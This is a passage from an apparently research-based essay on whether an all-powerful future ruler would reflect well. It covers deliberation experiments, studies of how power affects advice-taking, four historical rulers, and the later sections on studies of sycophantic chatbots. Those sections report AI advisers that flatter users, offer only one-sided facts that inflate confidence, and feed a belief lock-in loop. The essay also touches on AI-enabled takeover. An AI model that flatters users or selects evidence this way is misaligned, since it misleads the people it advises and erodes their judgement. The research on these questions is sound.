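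But two groups can move closer together while one of them becomes more extreme. One proposal was for the government to set up a savings bond for every newborn child. On a scale from 0 to 10, Democrats' average support fell from 6.8 to 3.5, while Republicans' fell from 2.7 to 1.4. The gap narrowed, but Republicans ended up more firmly opposed than before. Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats on cutting the number of refugees, while Democrats became more opposed to the cut. The weekend changed people's minds, but we can't tell from these results whether it made them humbler.

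#### Why the two experiments differ

The organisers in Dallas took several steps to prevent what happened in Colorado. They assigned people to groups at random, so most groups contained both Republicans and Democrats. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing materials, which gave the best arguments for and against each proposal. Trained moderators made sure groups covered both sides, and kept their own opinions to themselves. Participants didn't have to vote in front of the group or reach an agreement, and they gave their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire.

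Confidentiality can't be the whole explanation, because the Colorado participants became more extreme even when they stated their opinions anonymously. They seem to have changed their minds rather than just said what their neighbours wanted to hear. The briefings probably weren't enough on their own either. Fishkin and his co-authors report that at earlier events that tested the parts separately, people who only received information hardly changed their views.

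Experiments in Finland help separate the effects of moderators and mixed membership. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), people who already agreed with one another discussed a linguistic minority. Groups that talked freely became more extreme, as in Colorado, but groups that followed rules for fair discussion did not. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, found the same in 187 Finnish speakers who discussed the status of Swedish in Finland, half with rules and a moderator and half without. The two papers come from the same university and cover closely related work, so they aren't entirely independent. Both also tested the rules and moderation together, so it isn't clear which mattered.

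The mix of views in a group also matters. In *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) gave every group a moderator, rules and a short factual briefing, and varied only whether its members were like-minded or mixed. The 207 participants discussed immigration in groups of about eight. On a 14-point scale, opponents of immigration became 1.8 points more favourable after talking to supporters, but only 0.7 points after talking to other opponents. Supporters barely moved in mixed groups and became slightly more supportive among themselves. So a moderator and a briefing could make even a like-minded group more moderate, but meeting the other side had a much larger effect on those who changed.

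*What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) compared people who had become more extreme with people who had become more moderate in a Finnish experiment on immigration, and found no difference in their social backgrounds, thinking or emotions. If that is generally true, choosing a thoughtful and even-tempered ruler may be less important than making sure they talk to the right people in the right way.

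Dallas wasn't a lucky exception. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked at 21 similar events, comparing each small group's average opinion on each issue before and after discussion. Groups became more extreme in about 45% of 2,601 cases, and on average they became very slightly more moderate. Luskin and his co-authors don't regard the 45% as failures. If someone has a lukewarm opinion only because they have never thought about an issue, thinking about it properly may give them a strong one. (James Fishkin, who invented this kind of event, helped to write both this paper and the one on Dallas, so the Finnish results are useful as a check.)

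#### How long the effects last

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the Dallas participants again ten months later and found that their policy opinions had moved most of the way back. There was no clear lasting effect compared with the control group. The participants had gone home to their usual friends and news sources in the middle of a bitter election campaign.

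A year after the event, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and his co-authors think the weekend made people more engaged with politics, and that this affected how they voted. Reflection can evidently have lasting effects on what people do even when it has little lasting effect on the opinions they discussed.

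*Deliberation and Polarization* reports an experiment in which the good effects of discussion disappeared much faster. Its 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, first alone, then as a group, then alone again. Discussion made their choices fairer whether or not the group was like-minded, and the most selfish people in mixed groups changed the most. But the effect vanished once people were deciding alone again, so they seem to have been responding to the people in the room rather than becoming more generous. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a ruler's choice, because participants had to give up something of their own.

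### A ruler who chooses the conditions

Researchers in these studies decided who the participants met, what they read and which questions they answered. A secure ruler can choose all of this, so the results are more useful as advice to a ruler who wants to reflect well than as a prediction of what rulers will do.

A ruler could recreate most of the conditions in Dallas by inviting people who disagree with them, having opponents check the briefings, and giving the moderator real authority over the meeting. Equality would be harder to recreate. Fishkin and his co-authors attribute the warmer feelings between the parties partly to everyone meeting on equal terms, and nobody is on equal terms with a person who controls the country. The ruler might have to join an online discussion under a false name to find out how people argue with someone they don't fear.

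People also reason more carefully when they expect to have to justify their judgements to others, according to research by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that Fishkin and his co-authors cite. Voters in Dallas had to give reasons to a dozen strangers, but nobody can make a secure ruler give reasons to anyone. A ruler could, however, promise to publish their reasons.

The people who most need this kind of discussion may be the least willing to attend. In Finland, the people Grönlund and his colleagues invited had all said they were willing to come, but 97 of the 183 opponents of immigration did not show up. Those who stayed away were more strongly opposed than those who came. They had little at stake beyond a free Saturday and a gift certificate, while a ruler who suspects that a discussion will end with them giving up power has a much stronger reason to cancel it.

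It is also hard to know how far these results apply over a ruler's lifetime. The longest discussion lasted a few days, and nobody has tested what happens to people who reflect for decades. Mild biases might build up, or people might get bored of defending the same position and start to doubt it. The participants mostly discussed policies, which people can change their minds about without giving up their deepest values. None of them had power over the others, and having power may itself affect judgement.

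Timing might matter more for a ruler than for anyone in these experiments. The voters in Dallas and the people in Colorado could go home and drift back to their old opinions, but a ruler who makes a permanent decision at the end of such a meeting can't undo it. A ruler might share power irrevocably after a weekend like the one in Dallas and regret it by the following summer, or could lock in their own values just as quickly after a weekend with ten loyal advisers. Waiting several months before acting would protect against a hasty lock-in, but it would also give the ruler time to talk themselves out of sharing power.

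## What power does to a ruler's judgement

The people in those experiments had no power over one another, and nobody had to defeat rivals to take part. A future ruler will probably have wanted control badly enough to take it, and will have to think about ethics while holding it. So a ruler may be unusual to begin with, and power may change them further.

### Who gains power

MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects likely world dictators to have the traits psychologists call the "dark tetrad": sadism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson similarly argues that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that the kind of person who would seize power for a small group could come from the worst end of the range.

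This is hard to check directly because dictators rarely take personality tests. Anyone who diagnoses them from a distance already knows what they did, which may bias the diagnosis.

The share of rulers with these traits depends heavily on how strongly the struggle for power selects for them. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people are dangerously callous. If they are three times as likely as others to become rulers, about 6% of rulers will be callous. But people usually have to get past several obstacles to reach the top. If callous people are three times as likely to get past each of three obstacles, they are 27 times as likely to get past all three, and about 36% of rulers will be callous.

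Herd thinks powerful people are only modestly worse than average, which fits the first figure much better than the second. He observes that they usually care for their children and pets, try to do charitable work, and put their energy into beating rivals instead of tormenting individuals. This is also an impression rather than a measurement, and someone who is kind to the people and animals around them can still be terrible to everyone else.

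A takeover that relied on AI might select for different people, because it could require less political manoeuvring and less will to dominate others, and more technical foresight and understanding of what is at stake. If so, the person who ends up in charge might be no worse than average. But someone who took power with an obedient AI would need fewer allies, so being hard to work with would be less of an obstacle. And a person who takes over the world because they understand the stakes sounds a lot like the ruler in the case for permanent control, who wants the future to go well and doesn't trust anyone else with it.

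Davidson agrees with Herd that people with these traits often behave badly because it gets them something, and might behave better once their power was secure. This is more plausible for Machiavellianism than for sadism or a desire for revenge, which a secure ruler could indulge without risk. Narcissism could be a problem even in a ruler who never hurts anyone, because a person who needs admiration is unlikely to look for reasons they might be wrong.

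### Power, confidence and advice

Even a ruler with an ordinary character might become more confident and less willing to listen. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies that tested whether power has these effects. In the first, 208 people about to start business school rated how much power they had at work and how confident they were in their own judgement. About four co-workers of each person then rated how open that person was to other people's opinions. People who said they had more power were clearly more confident. Their co-workers also rated them as less open to advice, but this relationship was very weak, and it was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as gender and whether co-workers thought the person was a good leader.

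The other three studies measured how much people used advice. Participants guessed a number, saw someone else's guess, and could then change their own. If you guess that a university charges $20,000 a year, your adviser guesses $30,000, and you settle on $22,000, you have moved a fifth of the way toward your adviser's guess and given the advice a weight of 0.2. In one of these studies, which had 63 student participants, those who felt more powerful in their everyday relationships gave advice less weight.

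To test whether power was the cause, the researchers asked 254 adults to guess the value of the coins in three jars. The participants then spent about two minutes writing about a time they had power over someone, a time someone had power over them, or, in the control group, their recent meals. Those who recalled having power gave advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who recalled lacking it and 0.26 for the control group. They were also more confident in their guesses, but they had made those guesses before the writing task, so recalling power could not have made the guesses more accurate.

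The advisers in that study were always right, so ignoring them was bound to be a mistake. In the last study, 126 students received real guesses from earlier students, some good and some bad. As before, those who remembered having power gave advice less weight, 0.19 compared with 0.25. Their final guesses about tuition fees were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the other group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

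If you and your adviser are equally good at guessing and make independent errors, you do best by giving the advice a weight of 0.5, which cuts your typical error to 71% of what it would be if you guessed alone. The people who remembered being powerless gave advice a weight of 0.25, which would cut the error to 79%, so even they lost some of the benefit. Those who remembered having power lost a little more, because their weight of 0.19 would cut it only to 83%. A ruler who has never held power before therefore probably starts out listening too little.

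#### When the adviser is an expert

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) found much larger effects with a similar writing task. The 107 students in the study guessed people's weight from photographs and could earn a dollar for each guess within ten pounds. Those who remembered having power completely ignored the advice they were given 66% of the time, compared with 34% for the control group and 26% for those who remembered lacking power.

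People should listen more when an adviser knows more, and most did in a later experiment with 199 students. Participants who remembered being powerless ignored the advice 7% of the time when the adviser had scored in the top 5% in an earlier session, compared with 31% when the adviser was average. Participants who remembered having power ignored both kinds of adviser more than half the time. They also felt more competitive when the adviser was an expert, perhaps because accepting the advice meant admitting that someone else knew better.

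That suggested that people who feel powerful might ignore advice less often if they expected to cooperate with their adviser. The researchers tested this on 202 adults who had all written about having power. Before the participants received any advice, the researchers told some that they would work with their adviser on a later task, and others that they would compete. Those who expected to compete ignored experts 39% of the time, compared with 15% for those who expected to cooperate.

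Tost and colleagues also suggest making leaders feel secure in their position, so that experts seem less threatening. Herd would expect this to work, but none of the four experiments tested it. The participants who listened to experts also expected to need their adviser's help later, so the experiment may show that people listen to those they depend on. If so, a secure ruler, who doesn't need anyone's help, would have less reason to listen.

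Another reason to be cautious about these results is that Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paper, later faced allegations that data in several of her other papers had been fabricated, which she denies. The allegations did not concern this paper. Her co-authors set up a project called Many Co-Authors to record where the data in 138 of her joint papers came from, but the project has not vetted their answers. See and her colleagues found much smaller effects in the same direction, which are probably a better guide.

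#### Overconfidence and replication

*Power and overconfident decision making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports five experiments in which people who felt powerful made overconfident decisions and lost money as a result. In three of the experiments, participants remembered having power. Another gave them high-power or low-power roles, and one measured how much power they had at work, so the finding doesn't rest entirely on memories. In the workplace experiment, the link between power and overconfidence disappeared when people weren't thinking about the power they had. A ruler surrounded by guards and officials would probably find it hard to stop thinking about their power.

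Researchers have since become less confident that writing about a memory changes how powerful people feel. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies, and in the first two, standard methods failed to change participants' sense of power. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues offer one explanation in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. In their four experiments, the effects shrank or even reversed when people had trouble remembering a suitable event. Rinderknecht (2019), in *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power*, points out that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where researchers often recruit participants, dislike the writing task.

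The experiments on advice included only a weak check that the writing task had worked. Researchers asked participants how powerful they had felt in the situation they described. Someone who has just written about being in charge will say they felt very powerful, whether or not they feel powerful now.

Related experiments, in which small cues are meant to influence behaviour, have a poor replication record. Of 70 attempts to replicate them, 12 of the 18 involving an original author succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did. Writing for several minutes about your own life, as participants in the power studies did, is a stronger prompt than most of these cues, so the comparison may be unfair to those studies. I am more inclined to trust that power makes people confident than to trust any estimate of how much.

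The power people have in these experiments is also very slight. A student who spends a few minutes remembering a summer as a team captain can't punish an adviser, so has no reason to wonder whether the adviser is afraid. The experiments used questions with right answers, whereas nobody can look up whether a ruler's values are correct. They varied how much power people had, or felt they had, but not how secure that power was. To test Herd's claim, researchers would have to compare powerful people who might lose their position with equally powerful people who could not.

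### Four rulers

The four historical rulers below held real power for years. They differed in their beliefs and in how they used their power, which makes them useful to compare, but they are not a representative sample.

#### Marcus Aurelius

Marcus Aurelius, who ruled the Roman Empire from 161 to 180, worried about what power was doing to him. In the *Meditations*, a private notebook he wrote partly on campaign near the Danube, he warns himself not to turn into a Caesar and promises to change his mind gladly if anyone shows him he is wrong. He thanks a friend for teaching him to admire a monarchy that values its subjects' freedom above all. He also tells himself not to hope for Plato's republic, because nobody can change what people believe, and unless their beliefs change, they only groan and pretend to obey.

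Marcus Aurelius was sure of his Stoic philosophy but much less sure that he was living up to it. Stoicism taught that good character is the only true good and that everyone has a part to play in a rational universe. When Marcus came to power, he insisted that his adoptive brother, Lucius Verus, become emperor alongside him, and they ruled together until Verus died in 169.

In 177 Marcus made his 15-year-old son Commodus co-emperor. The four emperors before Marcus had each adopted an heir, but none of them had a living son, so their adoptions don't show that Marcus abandoned a system of choosing the best man. If he had passed over his son, the son and the new emperor would have been a danger to each other. Claudius, for example, favoured his stepson Nero over his own son Britannicus, who died within months of Nero taking power. Ancient writers say that Nero poisoned him.

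Marcus had little formal accountability. He told the Senate that even the house he lived in belonged to the people, but he depended on the army. In 175 Avidius Cassius, who governed Syria, heard a false report that Marcus was dead and declared himself emperor. His own officers killed him about three months later. Marcus also faced a plague and years of war on the northern frontier. Having an obvious heir made another revolt less likely.

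Circumstances therefore explain his choice better than Stoicism does, since nothing in Stoicism required a son to inherit. But his reflection was also limited, because in the *Meditations* he often considers how an emperor should behave and never seriously considers whether Rome should have one. According to the historian Cassius Dio, a senator under Commodus, Marcus left his son some of the best men in the Senate as guardians, and Commodus ignored their advice. The guardians had no power to stop him.

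#### Lenin

Lenin was far more certain about how society should develop. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), he argued that workers left to themselves would only form trade unions, and that socialist ideas had to come to them from outside. Before it seized power in 1917, his Bolshevik party had demanded an elected Constituent Assembly. In the election that November, the Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the votes, well behind the Socialist Revolutionaries.

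In his *Theses on the Constituent Assembly*, published that December, Lenin argued that the result was out of date because the Socialist Revolutionaries had split after drawing up their candidate lists and many people had voted before they could understand the revolution. He also said that a republic of soviets, or workers' councils, was a higher form of democracy, and that the interests of the revolution came before the Assembly's formal rights. The Assembly met in January 1918 and refused to endorse the Bolsheviks' programme. The government shut it down after a single session.

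The complaint about the candidate lists was reasonable, but it was a reason to hold another election. Lenin had called for one in the *Theses*, on condition that the Assembly accept Soviet power. Rosa Luxemburg, a Marxist revolutionary in a German prison, pointed out in *The Russian Revolution* that the Bolsheviks could have held new elections straight away. She shared much of Lenin's doctrine and still thought freedom had to extend to people who disagreed with the government, so Marxism alone doesn't explain what he did.

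Lenin still had to answer to other Bolsheviks. In February 1918, the party's Central Committee accepted Germany's peace terms only after he threatened to resign. But in March 1921 he persuaded the party's Tenth Congress to ban organised factions. A secret clause allowed the Central Committee to expel its own members by a two-thirds vote. Karl Radek, a leading Bolshevik who later died in one of Stalin's camps, supported the rule even though he said it might one day be turned against people like him.

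The threats were real, since the congress met while peasants were rebelling and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, once strong supporters of the Bolsheviks, were in revolt. But the Bolsheviks had already defeated the main White armies in the civil war, and Lenin told the congress that the new danger was greater than those armies had been. A ruler who reasons like this can always find an emergency, because each new enemy seems more dangerous than the one just defeated.

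Historians disagree about why the Bolsheviks became authoritarian. Richard Pipes mostly blamed Lenin's ideas and his desire for power, while Alexander Rabinowitch argued that the main cause was the Bolsheviks' struggle to survive. I think the two explanations are more compatible than either historian suggests, because Lenin relied on his doctrine to interpret the threats the Bolsheviks faced.

Lenin believed his opponents spoke for hostile classes, so he took their disagreement as a sign of danger, not a reason to doubt himself. He did change his mind about how to reach socialism, though not about who should decide. The congress that banned factions also stopped seizing grain from the peasants and began to allow private trade, which was a huge reversal.

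#### Khomeini

Ruhollah Khomeini worked out his doctrine long before he had any power. In 1970, while in exile in Iraq, he gave a series of lectures that were later published as *Islamic Government*. He argued that God's law covers every part of life and needs a government to carry it out. Shia Muslims believe that their rightful leader, the Twelfth Imam, has been hidden since the ninth century. Khomeini argued that until he returns, a just expert in Islamic law should govern with the same political authority as the Prophet. In Khomeini's view, God had already made the laws, so a parliament would only have to plan how to apply them.

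After the 1979 revolution, Khomeini was willing to accept, with small changes, a first draft of the new constitution that did not mention a ruling jurist. Liberals and leftists wanted an elected assembly to examine the draft. Clerics won most of the seats and added the guardianship of the jurist, which Khomeini then strongly supported. Voters approved the constitution that December, a month after militants had seized the American embassy.

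The constitution let a body of clerics dismiss the leader, but they were never likely to dismiss Khomeini. Other senior clerics could challenge him on religious grounds, and Ayatollah Shariatmadari did, until the government put him under house arrest. The regime also had dangerous enemies. Iraq invaded in 1980, and in summer 1981 bombs killed the president, the prime minister and dozens of other officials.

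In January 1988 Khomeini claimed more authority for the government than he had in his lectures. Clerics on the Guardian Council, which checks laws against Islam, had been blocking economic measures that the government wanted. The president, Ali Khamenei, said in a sermon that the government's authority lay within the limits of Islamic law. Khomeini corrected him in an open letter, writing that government is one of Islam's primary rules and takes priority even over prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. He added that the state could cancel agreements with its own people if they went against the interests of Islam and the country.

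A ruler who can cancel any agreement can't really share power. The letter also undermined the original argument, made in 1970, that jurists should rule because they knew God's law and would carry it out. By 1988 the ruling jurist could set much of that law aside.

Khomeini's wish to put clerics in charge came from doctrine, since he had argued for it in exile, when he had little prospect of ruling. But circumstances explain much of the timing and the expansion in 1988. Ervand Abrahamian's *Khomeinism* (1993) describes him as a flexible populist instead of a rigid fundamentalist, though he was flexible mainly when a rule got in the government's way. Later in 1988 his chosen successor, Hossein Ali Montazeri, protested against the execution of thousands of prisoners. Montazeri had helped write the guardianship of the jurist into the constitution, so Khomeini could hardly dismiss him as an enemy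 of the doctrine. Khomeini removed him as successor the following March.

#### Bhutan's fourth king

Jigme Singye Wangchuck became king of Bhutan in 1972, when he was 16, and spent much of his reign giving power away. He set up elected committees in the districts and then in the villages. In 1998 he let the National Assembly elect the ministers who would run the government, and pressed its reluctant members to accept a procedure for removing him by a two-thirds vote. He ordered work to begin on a written constitution in 2001 and gave up the throne to his son in 2006. Bhutan held its first parliamentary elections in 2008.

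Many of the king's subjects asked him not to give up power. In 2007, officials held a practice election with four invented parties, and the one that stood for tradition and used yellow, the king's colour, won 46 of the 47 seats. The king argued that a country should not depend on one person who rules by accident of birth. He was certain enough of this to overrule public opinion, so he was not simply less confident than Lenin or Khomeini, but his conviction happened to be one he could act on only by giving up power.

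His family may have influenced him as much as his own reflection did. In 1969 his father had persuaded the assembly to hold regular votes of confidence in the king, but the assembly dropped them soon after the son took over. The 2008 constitution was harder to undo. It requires kings to retire at 65, and parliament can remove them earlier if a referendum approves.

The king faced few rivals at home and had a powerful ally in India, although India's absorption of neighbouring Sikkim in 1975 showed what could happen to a small kingdom. This seems to support Herd's view that safety makes rulers generous, as does what happened when the king felt less safe. In the late 1980s his government became alarmed by the size of the Nepali-speaking minority in the south. It tightened the citizenship rules, made everyone wear northern dress in public and stopped teaching Nepali in schools. After protests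 in 1990, around 100,000 people, perhaps a sixth of the population, fled or were forced out. Michael Hutt tells their story in *Unbecoming Citizens* (2003).

The king shared power with the people who remained after his government had driven out many of those most likely to oppose it. Most of those driven out never got to vote in the elections. He probably pushed for democracy against his subjects' wishes out of conviction, but circumstances made it much less risky. The monarchy also survived and stayed popular, so he gave up less than a ruler with no dynasty to pass on would have.

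### The ruler missing from history

None of these rulers had secure, permanent power. Marcus needed his generals and Lenin needed his party. Khomeini was 76 when he took over and had to think about who would succeed him. Even the king of Bhutan could not ignore India. None had a truthful superintelligence or an army that could not desert, so we can't infer from them what a ruler with both would do.

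These cases also don't let us separate the effects of certainty from the effects of fear. Lenin and Khomeini each believed that a doctrine entitled people like them to rule, and both faced enemies who wanted to destroy their governments, so Herd can attribute their conduct to the enemies and his critics can attribute it to the doctrine. Marcus faced serious threats but had no such doctrine, and for most of his reign the king of Bhutan had neither the threats nor the doctrine. To settle the argument, we would need a ruler with Khomeini's certainty and nothing to fear, and there has never been one.

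Lenin and Khomeini did become somewhat safer, but neither relaxed. Lenin banned factions after the White armies had lost, and Khomeini removed Montazeri after the war with Iraq had stopped. Herd could fairly reply that both men were still far from safe, and that they were ill or old and had little time left to change. But a ruler who believes that God or history has chosen them may not feel safe even when nobody can overthrow them. They could still fear that people will stop believing, which a loyal army can't prevent.

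## Whether AI advisers open or close a ruler's mind

A future ruler who wanted to know whether their values were right could ask an AI adviser, and keep asking for centuries. Herd expects the adviser to flatter the ruler only if asked to, and the ruler to remember asking, while cousin_it expects rulers to insist on a yes-man. Nobody can test either prediction on a ruler with a superintelligence, but researchers have tested how today's chatbots affect people's certainty, whether people notice flattery, and how much of it they want.

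### How flattery affects certainty

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it tends to say what its user wants to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to recall a real personal conflict and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% higher on a scale of how right they had been, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

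In another of their experiments, 804 people imagined being in a dispute in which members of an online forum had judged them in the wrong. Those who read a supportive reply rated themselves 62% more in the right than those who read a critical one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with a further experiment, in which they told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply. This made no significant difference to how much the reply swayed them.

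These experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery. The criticism may have made people doubt themselves.

In the first of three experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with a chatbot that supported their view, challenged it, or had no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the supportive chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and people 4 points more certain. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme, and the one without instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

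Those are small changes after one short conversation, but a ruler might have thousands. The longest experiment gives some reason to doubt that the effects simply add up. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had twelve conversations with an AI about situations in which they might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship. People with a sycophantic AI ended up no more certain, and no less intellectually humble, than people with a neutral one, but they were more certain than people whose AI challenged them.

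But the sycophantic AI did affect how its users felt about other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied than the neutral group with their dealings with other people. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made users expect that getting a friend or relative to understand them would take more effort, and made them feel less need to talk the problem over with anyone.

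A ruler who always feels understood by their AI may stop inviting people who disagree, without ever deciding to avoid criticism. This could matter more than a change of a few points in how certain the ruler feels, because meeting people who disagreed moved opinions most in the Finnish discussions of immigration.

### Whether a ruler would notice

Herd's argument about memory assumes that rulers would recognise the flattery they had asked for, but participants in the experiments were bad at recognising flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the chatbot as objective or fair about equally often whether it supported or criticised them. Rathje and colleagues found that people thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. These participants hadn't asked for an agreeable chatbot, so the results don't test Herd's claim directly. They do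 suggest that a ruler who forgot the request, or whose officials had made it, couldn't rely on noticing the flattery.

A ruler could also make an AI adviser more sycophantic without asking for flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made a chatbot much more sycophantic by telling it to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards and in their reasons for it. A ruler facing a frightening decision might make the same request and remember it as asking for encouragement.

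An adviser can mislead a ruler without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. A sycophantic AI gives examples that fit the user's guess, while random examples of the true rule would sometimes contradict it. The user therefore grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. Even with an ordinary GPT model, people became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first round and the third.

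Suppose a ruler is 50% sure that people flourish best under a single ruler, and asks an AI for historical evidence. History contains plenty of evidence on both sides, but the AI mentions only facts that support the idea. The ruler assumes that the AI is choosing facts fairly, and that each one is twice as likely to come up if the idea is right as if it is wrong. After seven facts, the ruler will be more than 99% sure. All seven may be true, but the AI could have found seven such facts either way, so the ruler should still be at 50%.

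Even a ruler who reasons well may be misled by a sycophantic AI adviser. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which an ideal reasoner, who always updates correctly on new evidence, can still spiral into false confidence when talking with such an AI. A ruler who knew how the AI selected its facts could give them less weight, but would first need a reason to be suspicious.

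In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested whether one-sided facts or validation does more to make people extreme. They split agreeable and disagreeable chatbots into versions that offered facts and versions that only validated or disagreed (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The 1,183 participants became more extreme mainly because of the one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A ruler who banned compliments would therefore remove the most noticeable flattery but still be exposed to one-sided facts, which are more dangerous.

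### When talking to AI changes minds

AI can also talk people out of beliefs they hold strongly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short dialogues with an AI weakened believers' confidence in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging if a ruler's cruelty depends on a factual mistake.

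Evidence can refute a conspiracy theory but not a value, so there is less reason to expect an AI adviser to change the mind of a ruler whose facts are right but whose values are wrong. Whoever sets a persuasive AI's opinions can also use it for their own ends. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated AI.

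Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence that ordinary AI advice can widen people's views on moral questions as well as factual ones. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30. Some had right answers, such as estimating a tax bill. Others were moral, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to an AI for about three minutes.

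The AI was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the person was already leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, although most of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push people further in the direction they already leaned. The other 38% of considerations probably included points that people had overlooked. The effect was not significantly different for moral decisions. When the researchers told the AI to build people's confidence, the supportive share rose to 77% and the moderating effect disappeared, but people still didn't become more extreme than those who had no AI.

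These results seem to conflict with the work on personal disputes, but the two sets of experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took the user's side with one that took the opposite side. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary AI with no AI, which is closer to a ruler's choice of whether to consult one.

The ordinary AI moved people away from their first inclinations but also made them more certain that their final decision was right, and the more sycophantic version made them more certain still. On questions with right answers, people who used the ordinary AI became more accurate, so some extra confidence was reasonable. On the moral questions, nobody could check whether it was. A ruler could likewise adopt better values after talking to an AI and become more willing to make them permanent.

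In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked 200 people to discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. People who talked to this version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who talked to the ordinary version, but no more likely to change them. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in how many changed their opinions. Still, losing confidence might be enough to stop a ruler from locking in their values, even if they continued to believe in them.

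This evidence all concerns fairly shallow moral choices. Someone can decide to give a stranger another dollar without reconsidering how much strangers matter. No experiment has tested whether talking to an AI leads people to give up the values they have built their lives on, or to give up power over others.

### Whether people choose flattery

In most of these studies, researchers assigned participants a chatbot, but a ruler could choose one. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that it gave the best advice. Naveed and Fain likewise found that people rated the accuracy-first chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying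 than the other versions.

However, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results are compatible if people like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots provide, and dislike much less or much more.

Chatbots show considerable sycophancy. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues examined approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Naveed and Fain found that ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated opinion on survey questions 72% of the time, compared with 55% for an accuracy-first version. After repeated pressure from a user who was wrong, the ordinary version gave correct answers 60% of the time and the accuracy-first version 82%. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so stronger ones may do better. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard questions to 54 other models from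 eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Their own chatbot was about average.

If rulers are like the participants, most won't want the complete yes-man that cousin_it expects, but they may settle on an adviser that usually agrees with them. They could do so without ever making the kind of request that Herd thinks they would remember. Powerful people may also want more agreement than average, because people who felt powerful gave little weight to advice.

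### An adviser that learns its user's values

An AI adviser that serves a ruler for years could learn the ruler's values and tailor its advice to them. The ruler would find the advice sensible and trust it more. The adviser would then use its greater influence to repeat the ruler's own values, and the ruler might mistake this for an independent opinion.

Suppose a ruler is 80% sure of some principle. The adviser has learned its views from the ruler, so it also reports being 80% sure. If the ruler treats this as independent evidence, their confidence should rise to 94%. The adviser learns from the ruler again and now reports 94%, which takes the ruler to 99.6%, even though neither has found any new evidence.

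Qiu and colleagues study this kind of loop across a whole population in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). They use "lock-in" more narrowly than usual, to mean a population becoming entrenched in confident false beliefs. In their mathematical model, this happens when people and an AI learn from each other and the people trust the AI too much. In their simulations, the range of ideas shrinks before the population locks in, so a loss of diversity could serve as a warning.

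Qiu and colleagues then looked for such a loss in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They found that the variety of concepts in the conversations fell around the release of some new model versions, but they say this only partially supports their hypothesis. The drop doesn't show that anyone became more certain or more mistaken, and people may have started using the new versions for different tasks.

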